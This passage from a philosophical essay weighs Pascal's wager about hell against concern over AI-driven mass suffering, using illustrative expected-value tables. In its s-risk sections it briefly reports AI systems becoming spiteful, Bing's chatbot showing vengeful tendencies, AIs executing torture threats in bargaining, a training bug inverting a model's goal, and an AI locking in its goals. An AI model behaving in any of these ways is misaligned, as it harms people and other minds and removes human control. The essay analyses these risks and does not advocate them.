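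Disliking risk doesn't remove the need for a limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. That may justify turning down a long shot at a prize, but it strengthens the case for acting when the unlikely outcome is hell.

### From 2% to one in ten quadrillion

Many people act on risks of around one in a million, or pay others to. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure very rarely causes a fatal crash. Airliners still carry a second engine, and pilots still practise for an engine failure just after take-off. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing impact is about one in a million per century, or lower. Few people consider these precautions examples of Pascal's mugging.

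These examples show that one-in-a-million risks can count, but not that they justify a sacrifice of any size. Each airline passenger pays only a little toward the second engine. The table shows how large the possible loss must be, at each net credence, to justify the 100-unit burden of a religious life. One unit is one thoroughly miserable day.

| Net credence | Loss needed to justify the burden | Expected loss avoided if *L* = 1,000,000 |
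|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 5,000 days, or about 14 years | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 1,000,000 days, or about 2,700 years | 100 |
| 1 in 30,000 | More than 3,000,000 days, or about 8,200 years | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | More than 100,000,000 days, or about 274,000 years | 1 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion, as for Bostrom's mugger | More than 10<sup>18</sup> days | Practically nothing |

Bentham's Bulldog called a credence of 1 in 30,000 absurdly low for Christianity. It is about 33 times as high as one in a million, so someone who holds it can't consistently call it negligible while approving of second engines. With a limit of 1,000,000 units, it doesn't justify a lifetime of practice, but it would justify a burden of less than 33 units, such as a few weeks of serious reading. If her limit is 10,000,000 units instead, the lifetime of practice is worth it, and nobody knows how to set that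 limit.

The doubter can refuse much more easily when the chance is one in ten quadrillion. Either a threshold or a limit of 1,000,000 units lets her ignore the risk, and only a committed fanatic would object. She still has to accept the drawbacks of whichever rule she uses, but she can keep every ordinary precaution.

The doubter at 2% does not have this option. Hájek and Jackson point out that rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't help someone whose credence is low but not negligible. A threshold high enough to ignore a 2% chance would also permit her to board a plane with a one in fifty chance of crashing. If she instead tried to avoid the conclusion by limiting how bad a loss can be, she would have to say that no suffering could count for more than 14 years of misery, even a lifetime of torture. With a limit of 1,000,000 units, a 2% chance of the maximum loss would justify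 any burden below 20,000 units, or nearly 55 years of misery.

If she still feels that 2% is too small to bother with, Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust that feeling. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Monton's point that we live only once doesn't justify ignoring the risk either, since someone who will fly only once has just as much reason to avoid the dangerous plane.

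Her best reply is that engineers can count engine failures, whereas she got 2% by multiplying three guesses. That is a good reason to reconsider the figure, and she may lower it to 1 in 5,000 or 1 in a trillion. But she would need arguments about God and damnation to support the lower number, and if she still thinks 2% is right after considering them, she should use it in the calculation.

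## Is worrying about AI-driven suffering the same argument?

Both arguments multiply a disputed probability by an enormous loss, so anyone who rejects one for having that form must reject the other too. A person can consistently work against AI-driven suffering and ignore hell if she thinks hell is much less probable, or that she can do more about AI-driven suffering. But she can't defend her choice with the high probabilities that people often quote for an AI disaster, because those are mostly estimates of human extinction rather than of suffering.

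### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Someone might inflict suffering on purpose, or cause it as a by-product of pursuing something else. Suffering also arises naturally, as when wild animals starve or get sick, and this may happen to animals on other planets too. AI matters mainly to the deliberate and by-product cases.

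In factory farming, animal suffering is a by-product of producing cheap meat. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and by 2020 the number had reached about 70 billion. A future civilisation might treat digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) the same way. It could force enormous numbers of them to do its computing. It could also simulate the evolution of life in detail to predict how civilisations on other planets would behave. If the simulated animals were conscious, they would suffer from hunger and predation as real ones do.

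Deliberate cruelty could come from people or from AI systems. A sadistic dictator with advanced AI might stay in power indefinitely and harm far more people than any past tyrant. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to go with narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually likely to seek power. An AI system could also become spiteful if its training happened to reward harming others, or if it imitated vengeful people in its training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of Bing's chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023.

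Conflict between AI systems could cause suffering even if none of them has suffering as a goal. Suppose two systems with different goals are bargaining over resources, and one threatens to torture minds that the other values. If the bargaining fails, the first system may carry out its threat so that others will believe its future threats. A deal would have been better for both, but that is also true of most human wars, and the things that lead rational opponents to war could lead AI systems into conflict too.

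The victims could be humans, animals or digital minds, with digital minds accounting for the largest numbers. *Digital Minds* reports an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours. Digital minds could also multiply and quickly outnumber humans. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. If they can't, AI could still help someone oppress people or spread wild animals through space, but one of the main ways the number of victims could become astronomical would be ruled out.

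### How likely is it?

The organisations that study s-risks tend to describe their probability in words rather than numbers. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, considers s-risks plausible and thinks their probability may not be negligible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* says that nobody can calculate the probability precisely, but that it seems unreasonable to treat it as negligible. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. It also gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence that one will happen, and most intelligent agents have goals that don't involve increasing suffering.

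When people give numbers, they are usually estimating something other than the chance of AI-driven suffering. A table in Sampson's summary, posted in March 2025, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and unaligned AI has goals that conflict with ours. The 1 in 10 is neither an estimate of the chance of AI-driven suffering nor an upper limit on that chance, because it includes painless extinction, which is not an s-risk, and excludes s-risks such as a flourishing civilisation that exploits trillions of digital minds.

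One of the Center for Reducing Suffering's arguments for its judgement is that there are many independent routes to an s-risk, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. Even if digital minds were impossible, for example, a cruel regime or an enlarged system of factory farming could still cause immense suffering. If there were ten such routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 in 100.

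This argument multiplies the probability we start with, so it can't show by itself that the total is worth worrying about. Ten routes at 1 in a billion each would give a total of only 1 in 100 million. The routes also aren't fully independent, since many require humanity or its machines to settle space. If all ten depended on one condition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, their combined probability could not exceed 1 in 1,000.

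A better argument for worrying about AI-driven suffering is that its causes are familiar. Tyrants have inflicted suffering deliberately, people have caused it through indifference in farming and war, and nature has produced it for hundreds of millions of years. New technology could make these causes more powerful and increase the number of victims. Even a disaster that affected a small fraction of a very large population could involve more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

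Given these precedents, it is very hard to defend a probability as low as 1 in 10 quadrillion, the figure for Bostrom's mugger. But we can't tell from them whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is closer to the truth, because nobody has yet had the technology to cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The calculations below use an invented figure of 1 in 1,000.

### Sampson's dilemma

Sampson argues that secular longtermists must either take up preventing hell as a cause or give up most of their existing causes. He calls the damnation of trillions of people a "religious catastrophe" and compares it with the catastrophes longtermists already try to prevent.

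Sampson first argues that any catastrophe in this universe is finite, because the universe will eventually run down and life will end. Hell lasts for ever, so its badness is either infinite or grows without limit. He also asks readers to compare eternal hell for trillions with climate change, nuclear war and killer AI, even if each of these led to extinction. He expects them to find hell worse every time.

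He then argues that hell is about as probable as the other catastrophes, using the evidence from natural theology, religious belief and philosophers' opinions discussed earlier. In his table, nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and an asteroid or comet has about a 1 in a million chance. He concludes that if hell is at least as bad and at least as probable as these catastrophes, it is at least as important.

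A longtermist might reply that worrying about hell is like paying Pascal's mugger. Sampson answers that this depends on how she responds to the mugger. If she ignores only vanishingly small probabilities, she can't ignore hell, because its probability isn't vanishingly small. If she thinks we should pay the mugger, she should certainly act on the risk of hell. He concludes that whatever she says about the mugger must apply equally to hell and to the catastrophes longtermists usually worry about.

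This most challenges people who support work on asteroid risk. They already act on a risk of about 1 in a million, so they can't dismiss hell as too improbable unless their credence in it is even lower. The sceptic in the earlier examples has a credence of 2% in the exclusivist Christian hell alone, so could not dismiss hell on those grounds.

But Sampson goes too far when he says that nobody can rationally treat hell and the other catastrophes differently. Someone who gives hell 1 chance in a trillion and an s-risk 1 in 1,000 can ignore hell because of its low probability and still work on s-risks. Her credence in hell may be too low given the evidence, but she isn't being inconsistent. Only a fanatic, who acts on any chance of an endless loss, however small, would have to act on both.

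Being "at least as important" also doesn't by itself make a cause worth donating to. A donor needs to know how much her money will change, and she may think missions achieve little, however terrible hell would be. In his comment on Sampson's summary, Cody Fenwick argues that reducing the number of people in hell is intractable because there is no reliable way to reach agreement on religious questions.

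Disagreement alone does not make a problem intractable. Given the earlier credences, converting uncommitted people to Christianity still lowers their expected loss. A stronger objection is that a mission may remove people's excuse of ignorance and so send more of them to hell than it saves. A donor could consistently fund AI research instead of missionaries for that reason. But the objection doesn't address her own risk of damnation, because she has already heard the message.

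### Does Brennan's reply cover suffering?

In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) warned against dismissing an argument just because it resembles Pascal's wager, without checking whether its probabilities are actually small. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar complaint in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*. He thinks anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging should seriously reconsider.

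Ozy Brennan applies this to AI. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None gave a tiny probability and then argued that it mattered because the future is enormously valuable. Brennan's own estimate is about 1%, roughly the proportion of people who have red hair. We reason about chances of that size all the time, and preparing for them is ordinary foresight.

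Brennan also points out that some people building AI say it might kill everyone. Engineers who work on sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines don't say this about their inventions. If a technology's developers are unsure whether it will cause extinction, that uncertainty is itself a reason to regulate it strictly.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls extinction from AI a Pascalian worry, but we can't simply repeat it for suffering. An AI that killed everyone would cause an s-risk only under some further condition, such as having a use for minds that suffer. The next table shows how much depends on the gap between the two probabilities. The left-hand column uses Brennan's estimate and the lowest of the three usual answers from AI safety workers, and the other columns use invented ratios.

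| Chance of extinction | S-risk 10 times less likely | 100 times less likely | 10,000 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

All of these ratios would fit the Center on Long-Term Risk's statement that the worst s-risks are "much less likely" than extinction. In the first two columns of ratios, the risk is no lower than Bentham's Bulldog's figure of 1 in 10,000. In the last, it is lower than that but still at least 1 in a million, which Lewis (2022) proposes as a conservative threshold in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. So the reply can still work when applied to suffering instead of extinction, but only if an argument about suffering supports the new number.

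The testimony for s-risks is also weaker. Brennan relies partly on developers who have no obvious wish to make their own product sound deadly, whereas much of the case for s-risks comes from organisations that exist to reduce them. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to join such an organisation, just as people who already believe in God are more likely to study the philosophy of religion.

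Brennan's reply also has the awkward consequence that if a 1% chance of extinction isn't Pascalian, neither is a 2% chance of hell. Brennan rejects Pascal's wager partly because so many religions threaten unbelievers with hell, but these threats don't generally cancel out for someone who would otherwise belong to no religion. Brennan also objects that people reason badly about infinities and tiny probabilities. That may be a reason to leave infinity out of the calculation, but a 2% chance isn't tiny. Someone who takes the risk from AI seriously but dismisses hell as too improbable has to argue that hell is much less likely than 2%.

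### Where the probabilities come from

A doubter's credence in hell depends mainly on testimony, scripture and arguments about God. People who argue that s-risks matter start from causes that can be observed, such as indifference to farm animals, and ask what would happen if those causes operated on a larger scale. A sceptic already accepts that the causes exist, so she has some reason to find s-risks more credible than hell.

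It matters less than it may seem that no one has ever observed hell or an s-risk. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi called a "remote possibility". When another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

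Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's real mistake was to say ten per cent at all, though one could take the exchange as a lesson about multiplying small probabilities by large losses. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, but nobody would have expected to by then, even if one was possible. Known physics suggested that it was, and only an undiscovered fact could have prevented it. Yudkowsky also suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent just to end the conversation.

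Nobody has observed hell or an s-risk, but this is only weak evidence against either, because living people would not expect to observe hell and the technology for an s-risk doesn't exist yet. For hell to exist, people must survive death in some form, which nothing in current science suggests. An s-risk would require a smaller departure from what we know, since a civilisation that settled space and kept animals as we do now could cause one even if computers can never be conscious.

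But an s-risk can be possible without being likely. Several governments had a strong reason to produce a chain reaction once physicists knew it was possible, but few people would have a reason to create suffering for its own sake. A civilisation able to settle space may also be able to get what it wants without causing any suffering. A theist will also find the contrast less striking, because someone who already believes in a God who judges the dead needs far fewer further assumptions to believe in hell.

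Yudkowsky also rejects any rule of reasoning that would lead people to ignore a catastrophe even if it were coming. This counts against dismissing s-risks because they sound like science fiction, or hell merely because it is a religious idea. We can still conclude from evidence that either one is improbable, as long as different evidence could have led us to the opposite conclusion.

### What new evidence could show

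Evidence about s-risks should improve over the coming decades. Researchers can study whether some ways of training AI systems make them spiteful, and whether systems with different goals cooperate. They can also watch how people treat animals as technology advances. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that cultivated meat, grown from cells without raising an animal, may eliminate the demand for factory farming. If it did, that would suggest technology tends to remove suffering that people cause for convenience. If people kept the farms anyway, an s-risk arising as a by-product would look more likely.

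Historians and philosophers can also change a person's credence in hell, for example by dating a text or finding a flaw in an argument. But the most direct evidence would come only after death, too late to act on. Someone working on s-risks can expect to learn whether her assumptions are wrong while she still has time to change her plans, so research is a more useful first step for her than for someone worried about hell.

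The contrast is weaker on the important question of whether digital minds could suffer. An AI system trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly without feeling any, and philosophers may never agree on a test. A person could therefore remain as unsure about whether digital minds suffer as about God.

### Finite suffering and endless suffering

As Sampson argues, hell could be much worse than any s-risk, because the universe limits how long AI-driven suffering can last. Someone who works on s-risks only because they would be so bad therefore has trouble explaining why she ignores hell. If she also accepts fanaticism, any ordinary chance of preventing an endless hell outweighs everything she could do about AI.

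Even if she gives hell a finite length, the calculation doesn't clearly favour s-risks. The earlier donor who hoped to keep one person out of hell prevented an expected loss of 10,000 units. Compare a donation against an s-risk in which a trillion digital minds would each suffer for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With all figures again invented:

| | Donation to a mission | Donation against an s-risk |
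|---|---|---|
| Total loss at stake, in miserable days | 1 billion | 10 quadrillion |
| Probability of the danger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the donation prevents it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Expected loss prevented | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The donor can't decide which to support from the size of the loss alone. The s-risk is ten million times as large as one person's damnation, but she has only one ten-millionth as much influence over it. The mission would be the better choice if hell lasted ten times as long, while the donation against the s-risk would be better if it had a 1 in 100 million chance of success.

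A limit on how much any loss can count would reduce the extra weight given to an endless hell. If both the s-risk and hell reached the limit, she could compare them by probability and by how much she could do about each.

Physics also limits how large an s-risk can be, because suffering needs enough matter, energy and time to occur, but someone inventing a religion can make its hell as bad as they like. A commenter on Sampson's summary describes a religion in which an infinite number of people suffer whenever God condemns one person. Nobody believes in this religion, but a fanatic would have to take it more seriously than Christianity unless an equally bad invented hell for the opposite conduct cancelled it out.

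The two arguments may also differ in who is at risk. The argument about hell can appeal to someone who cares only about herself, because she might be damned. Most of the minds that would suffer in an s-risk would not exist until long after her death, so she has reason to prevent it only if she cares about other beings. The Center on Long-Term Risk bases its case on the moral importance of future beings and the urgency of preventing intense suffering. A selfish person could therefore consistently act on the argument about hell and ignore s-risks. Someone who cares more about others than about herself could still conclude that religious missions do too little good to fund.

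### How much one person can change

Whether an effort to prevent a disaster is justified depends on how likely the effort is to make a difference, not just on how likely the disaster is. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to divert it by singing in return for five pounds. The asteroid is a serious danger, but the singing is almost certainly useless, so paying the stranger would almost certainly waste the money.

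This seems to count against working on AI, since one person can hardly change what happens to a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky answers that a small effect of one's own effort is different from a small probability of the whole scenario. In a large project, each extra dollar may raise the probability of success only slightly, and he doesn't consider that Pascalian. In his view, a project becomes Pascalian when its whole route to success is very unlikely and its supporters use the size of the payoff to stop anyone asking whether another project would be better.

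Engineers face the first situation every day. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one or fewer buildings per million may collapse each year. A single careless inspection rarely brings a building down, but people still praise careful inspectors. In *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, Wiblin (2012) compares one person's effect on existential risk with voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but few people think voters have fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

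The next table shows where the small number lies in several choices. All its figures are illustrative.

| | Chance the scenario is real | Chance that one person's act makes the difference if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Certain | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Voting against a dangerous candidate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million |
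| Working to prevent an s-risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Funding a mission to save one person | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Becoming a Christian oneself | 1 in 50 | Certain | 1 in 50 |

A strict expected-value calculation uses only the last column, where the voter and the s-risk worker have the same chance of success. The earlier columns matter because people can combine their efforts. If 10,000 people each removed one ten-thousandth of the s-risk, together they would remove the whole 1 in 1,000 risk. But if 10,000 people paid the mugger, they would all depend on the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth.

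Yudkowsky's distinction can therefore be used to defend work on s-risks against the objection that one person's contribution is too small, but not against the objection that s-risks themselves are extremely improbable. If their probability were 1 in a trillion, even a perfectly successful campaign would probably have nothing to prevent, and he would advise looking for a more likely danger of similar size.

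The distinction doesn't make hell Pascalian either. For a doubter with a credence of 2%, neither number in the bottom row is tiny, because she has far more control over her own religion than over the future of AI. To claim that AI passes the test and hell doesn't, she again has to defend a much lower credence in hell.

Brennan also warns that the optimiser's curse applies to both causes. A person who compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one she has overestimated. Suppose ten charities would each do 100 units of good, but her guesses range from 50 to 200. She will choose the charity she rated at 200 and get only half the good she expected. Wilder guesses are likely to lead to larger disappointments, so she should reduce speculative estimates before comparing them with reliable ones. That favours conventional charity over both missions and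 s-risk work, unless the estimates for those are still much higher after the reduction.

### Efforts that could make things worse

Trying to prevent one kind of s-risk from AI may increase another, just as joining a religion could lower the risk of hell from one god and raise it from his rival.

The clearest case is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system with one of those goals might kill everyone to get resources but would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer. A system that accurately represents suffering in order to prevent it is in one respect more dangerous, because a single error could make it pursue suffering instead. OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind while training a language model to avoid responses that people rated badly. A bug reversed the goal,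 and the model learned to produce as many of those responses as possible.

Whether alignment work reduces suffering then depends on how often it ends in a near miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI with unrelated goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing vast suffering, a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance, and a fully aligned AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Alignment work replaces the first of these with one of the other two.

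| Chance that alignment work ends in a near miss | Resulting chance of vast suffering |
|---|---|
| No alignment work | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.6 in 1,000 |
| 9% | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 in 1,000 |

The work helps if near misses are rarer than about 1 in 11, and does harm if they are more common. The two effects cancel only at that rate, just as the gains and losses from changing religion cancel at only one point. Someone who doesn't know whether the true rate is higher or lower has no reason to assume that the effects cancel.

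Even complete success at aligning AI could lead to suffering. A malevolent ruler could use an obedient AI to inflict it, and a well-meaning civilisation could fill other planets with wild animals without protecting them from hunger and disease. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that work on alignment is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, although it could also prevent an unaligned AI from causing suffering. This is a practical reason to estimate the risks of extinction and suffering separately. A donor who substitutes one estimate for the other may fund work that makes extinction less likely but suffering more likely.

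Campaigners can also undo one another's work, as rival missionaries do. Suppose some people lobby a government against settling space because they fear it will spread suffering, while others lobby for it because they hope to build a great civilisation. If they are equally persuasive, both groups waste their money. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests they could do better by compromising, for example by agreeing to settle space with protections against suffering. Christians and Muslims have less scope to compromise because neither can change what God requires.

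Publicity could also cause harm. A commenter on Sampson's summary warns that campaigning against a terrible act may suggest it to someone who had never considered it, and that they may find it more attractive if they dislike the campaigners. The danger is greatest for deliberate s-risks, because a would-be blackmailer could learn which threats people fear most. It hardly applies to factory farming, which can continue without further publicity.

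Someone who fears these effects can choose work less exposed to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours research on making AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, ways of avoiding near misses, and better security and coordination among AI laboratories. It also suggests promoting moral norms against taking risks of large-scale suffering. These options resemble the acts of charity that both Christianity and Islam recommend, because they could reduce the expected loss under several assumptions about what will go wrong.

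No such project is certain to help, and cluelessness about the distant future remains a problem. One answer is to look for persistent states, conditions that would last for a very long time once they began. If the first powerful AI system could make its goals permanent, influencing those goals might matter for millions of years. A person would then need to predict only the events leading to the system's creation, not everything afterwards. She would still have to know which goals make suffering more likely, and the near-miss example shows that the goals closest to ours are not always the safest.

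## What should someone with a small credence in hell do, and how much should they worry?

Someone with a credence of a few percent in hell has good reason to study the religions that teach it and to follow the requirements they share, because these steps require little sacrifice and she can take them without pretending to believe. Adopting one of them would protect her more, but only if she can come to believe it. She has much less reason to worry, since worry lowers her risk only when it leads her to act.

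### Trying to believe

The doubter can wager by believing or by acting, which Jackson calls the doxastic wager and the acceptance wager.

The usual objection to a doxastic wager is that people can't believe things at will. Nobody can believe it is raining just because someone offers her money to. Hájek and Jackson therefore ask what options a wagerer has, and whether the best one is trying to wager, intending to wager or something else. If she can only try, her calculation has to include the chance that she fails.

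In the running example, real Christian faith would lower the doubter's expected loss by 20,000 units, and the burden of practice is 100 units. Suppose her attempt has a 50% chance of producing belief, and there is a 50% chance that God would accept a belief that began as a bet. The attempt then lowers her expected loss by a quarter of 20,000, or 5,000 units, which leaves 4,900 after the burden. It is worth making unless the combined chance is below 1 in 200. For a sceptic whose credence in the Christian hell is 1 in 5,000, the same attempt prevents an expected loss of only 50 units, which is less than the 100-unit burden, so it isn't worth making.

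A more serious objection is that Pascal's method of producing belief would work equally well for a false religion. If a year of masses would convince the doubter of Christianity and a year at a mosque would convince her of Islam, her conviction is not evidence for either. It may also stop her from noticing that she chose the wrong one.

Jackson cites the philosopher William James, who took the opposite view. He argued that a religion is hard to evaluate from outside and that some evidence may be available only to people who have committed to it. He may be right, but before committing, the doubter should decide what she would expect to find if the religion were false. Otherwise she is likely to treat whatever happens as evidence for it.

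### Would God accept a faith that began as a bet?

James also thought that faith adopted after a "mechanical calculation" would lack the inner soul of real faith. He wrote that if we were in God's place, we would probably take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward.

Jackson replies that motives often change, so a wager that starts as cold calculation can lead to deep commitment. She adds that the motive can be better from the beginning, because a person may think that God, if he exists, would be so valuable to know that even the possibility is a reason to seek him. This reply is less suited to someone who only wants to avoid hell than to someone who hopes for God's company.

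Fear doesn't disqualify a person in either religion, though. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, sorrow for sin that comes from fear of damnation is imperfect but still a gift of God, and it can prepare a person for forgiveness in confession. The Qur'an (32:16) praises believers who call on God in fear and hope. Both passages are about people who already believe in God, so they may not apply to a doubter.

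Christianity and Islam are both much clearer that pretending to believe is not enough. *The effectiveness of religion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what each requires for salvation. In Romans 10:9, Paul asks people to believe in their hearts as well as declare their faith aloud, and in Matthew 7:21 Jesus warns that not everyone who calls him "Lord" will enter heaven. In Islam, a famous hadith teaches that the worth of actions depends on intentions, and the Qur'an condemns hypocrites.

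None of these texts condemns a person for how her faith began. Someone who recites the creed while thinking it false is pretending, but she stops pretending once she believes it, even if she first went to church because of a calculation.

*Common objections to Pascal's wager* suggests treating whether a god would accept a belief adopted for gain as one more uncertainty. If two gods are equally probable and only one might accept such a belief, the doubter should wager on that one. If the stricter god is probable enough, she may do better to look for a belief that doesn't rest on gain, which she might reach by studying the evidence but not by calculating.

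### Practising without belief

An acceptance wager doesn't require believing at will, but it may not satisfy a God who requires faith. Suppose the doubter practises Christianity without believing it, and thinks there is a 10% chance that this would keep her out of the Christian hell. The table shows how the result changes if, when her practice fails to keep her out, God punishes her more severely than other outsiders.

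| Extra severity if her practice doesn't count | Effect on her expected loss, including the burden |
|---|---|
| None | Falls by 1,900 |
| 10% | Falls by 100 |
| 20% | Rises by 1,700 |

A small penalty for pretence is enough to reverse the result, because her practice is much more likely to fail than to succeed.

She can reduce this danger by being open about her doubts. If she tells the priest or imam that she is unsure and leaves out the words she can't honestly say, she can attend services without deceiving anyone. In Mark 9, a father tells Jesus, "I believe; help my unbelief", and Jesus heals his son. The father had more faith than someone with a credence of 2%, but the story suggests that admitting doubt doesn't offend God.

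Jackson's advice to act as if Christianity is true is for people who are ready to try it but still have reservations. For someone who has no wish for Christianity to be true, a month of acting this way may simply be unpleasant. It may also hurt members of the congregation who think she is a fellow believer.

### Doing what both religions require

Someone can help the poor and pray to the creator without choosing between Christianity and Islam. Both religions ask for these things, so the reasons for doing them add up instead of cancelling. The same is true of avoiding conduct that both religions condemn. *The effectiveness of religion* quotes a passage in which Paul excludes thieves, drunkards and swindlers from the kingdom of God, and Islam also forbids theft, drinking and fraud.

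This policy helps with some other religions too. Mainstream Judaism teaches that righteous non-Jews have a share in the world to come if they keep a short set of laws. These forbid murder, theft, idolatry, blasphemy, sexual immorality and cruelty to animals, and require people to set up a system of justice. Most people already follow most of these laws.

Shared conduct also has a benefit that doesn't depend on any god existing. If the doubter gives a tenth of her income to hungry people, they get fed even if there is no afterlife, whereas she would have lost the time if she had spent forty years at prayers she found tedious.

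But conduct common to both religions leaves out what exclusivists consider essential, such as faith in Christ or acceptance of Muhammad as a prophet. In the earlier example, generosity saved the doubter 4,500 units, compared with 19,900 for becoming a Christian. Shared conduct is a good first step for someone who can't yet believe either religion, but it leaves most of the danger in place if one of the strict doctrines is true.

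### The atheist's wager

The philosopher Michael Martin argued in 1990 that a good life is a better bet than an evil one, with or without religious belief. A benevolent god would reward good people even if they didn't believe in him, and if no god exists, good people still leave the world better than they found it.

This is a sound argument for being good if those are the only two possibilities, but it leaves out the gods the doubter fears. Like Duncan's god who saves everyone, a god who saves all good people doesn't affect her choice among Christianity, Islam and neither, so Christianity is still ahead by 19,900 units.

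The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg has argued that a perfectly just god would be more likely to reward moral sincerity and intellectual honesty than belief for its own sake. Such a god might object to someone who talked herself into a faith against the evidence. If so, she has a reason not to convert by calculation, and she should count him with the god who punishes believers. But he would not object to someone who came to believe honestly, so he favours honesty more than unbelief.

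Some critics make the reverse complaint, that following Pascal's wager means being a believer instead of being good. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* answers that a person who thinks God is more likely to be good than malevolent has a strong reason to act morally. The wager applies to conduct as well as belief, so following it rarely means doing something she is confident is wrong, even if she expects forgiveness.

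### What a month of study is worth

Studying first is valuable if it could change what the doubter does. Suppose that without further study she would become a Christian and come to believe sincerely, leaving her with an expected loss of 10,100 units. She considers first spending a month reading about how strong the evidence is for each religion.

She thinks the reading has an 80% chance of favouring Christianity somewhat and a 20% chance of reversing the order of her credences. As before, *c* is her credence in exclusivist Christianity and *m* is her credence in exclusivist Islam.

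| Result of the month | Chance | *c* | *m* | Expected loss if she becomes a Christian anyway | Expected loss if she follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Christianity | 80% | 2.25% | 0.5% | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Favours Islam | 20% | 1% | 3% | 30,100 | 10,100, as a Muslim |
| Average | | 2% | 1% | 10,100 | 6,100 |

The averages of *c* and *m* over the possible results of the reading have to match her present credences. If she expected the reading to raise *m* on average, she would already have a reason to raise it now.

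The month of reading is worth 4,000 units, the difference between the last two averages. All of that comes from the second row, where she avoids 20,000 units of expected loss by changing her mind. Even if she hated every day of it, she would lose only 30 units. The month would still be worthwhile if the chance of a reversal this large were only about 1 in 670.

She might die before she finishes. A healthy forty-year-old has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in any given month. Dying uncommitted instead of as a Christian would add 20,000 units to her expected loss, so a month's delay adds about 2 units. Putting off the decision for ten years, with perhaps a 2% chance of dying in that time, adds 400. She should therefore set a date for finishing, or practise her more probable religion while she reads.

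The result doesn't depend on hell being finite. She has a 1% chance of going to hell as a Christian if she doesn't study, and studying lowers her average chance to 0.6%. That reduction is far larger than the risk added by a month's delay.

Studying the historical evidence for the resurrection and for Muhammad's prophethood could reverse the order of *c* and *m*. A month on the origin of the universe is unlikely to, because arguments about whether God exists usually change both in the same proportion. She could also study what each religion says happens after death to followers of the other. If Islam's punishment for Christians is harsher than Christianity's for Muslims, that might change her choice even if *c* and *m* stayed the same.

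Study is less valuable for someone with much lower credences. If *c* and *m* were both a thousand times smaller, neither religion would be worth the burden of practising it, and learning which was slightly more probable would not change the person's decision. The month of study would be worthwhile only if it had some chance of greatly raising *c* or *m*.

*The effectiveness of religion* raises the objection that learning about Islam or Catholicism may be an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that harms the person who acquires it. Both religions excuse some people who have never properly heard their message, so studying them could remove that excuse. This is a real concern for someone who knows almost nothing about either religion, but it matters less to the doubter in the example, who has already heard both messages. Someone who avoids a subject to stay ignorant can also hardly claim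 that her ignorance is blameless.

Jackson thinks the wager makes it easier for Christians to study objections to their faith, because they can rationally remain committed even if their credence falls a lot. But if nothing a believer could learn would change her commitment, studying doesn't protect her from having chosen the wrong religion.

### Paying for missions

*Common objections to Pascal's wager* points out that someone who is certain she can't choose her beliefs can still act on the wager by persuading other people to believe, or by donating to organisations that do. Her motives don't affect the sincerity of a convert who finds a preacher convincing, because the convert hasn't made a bet.

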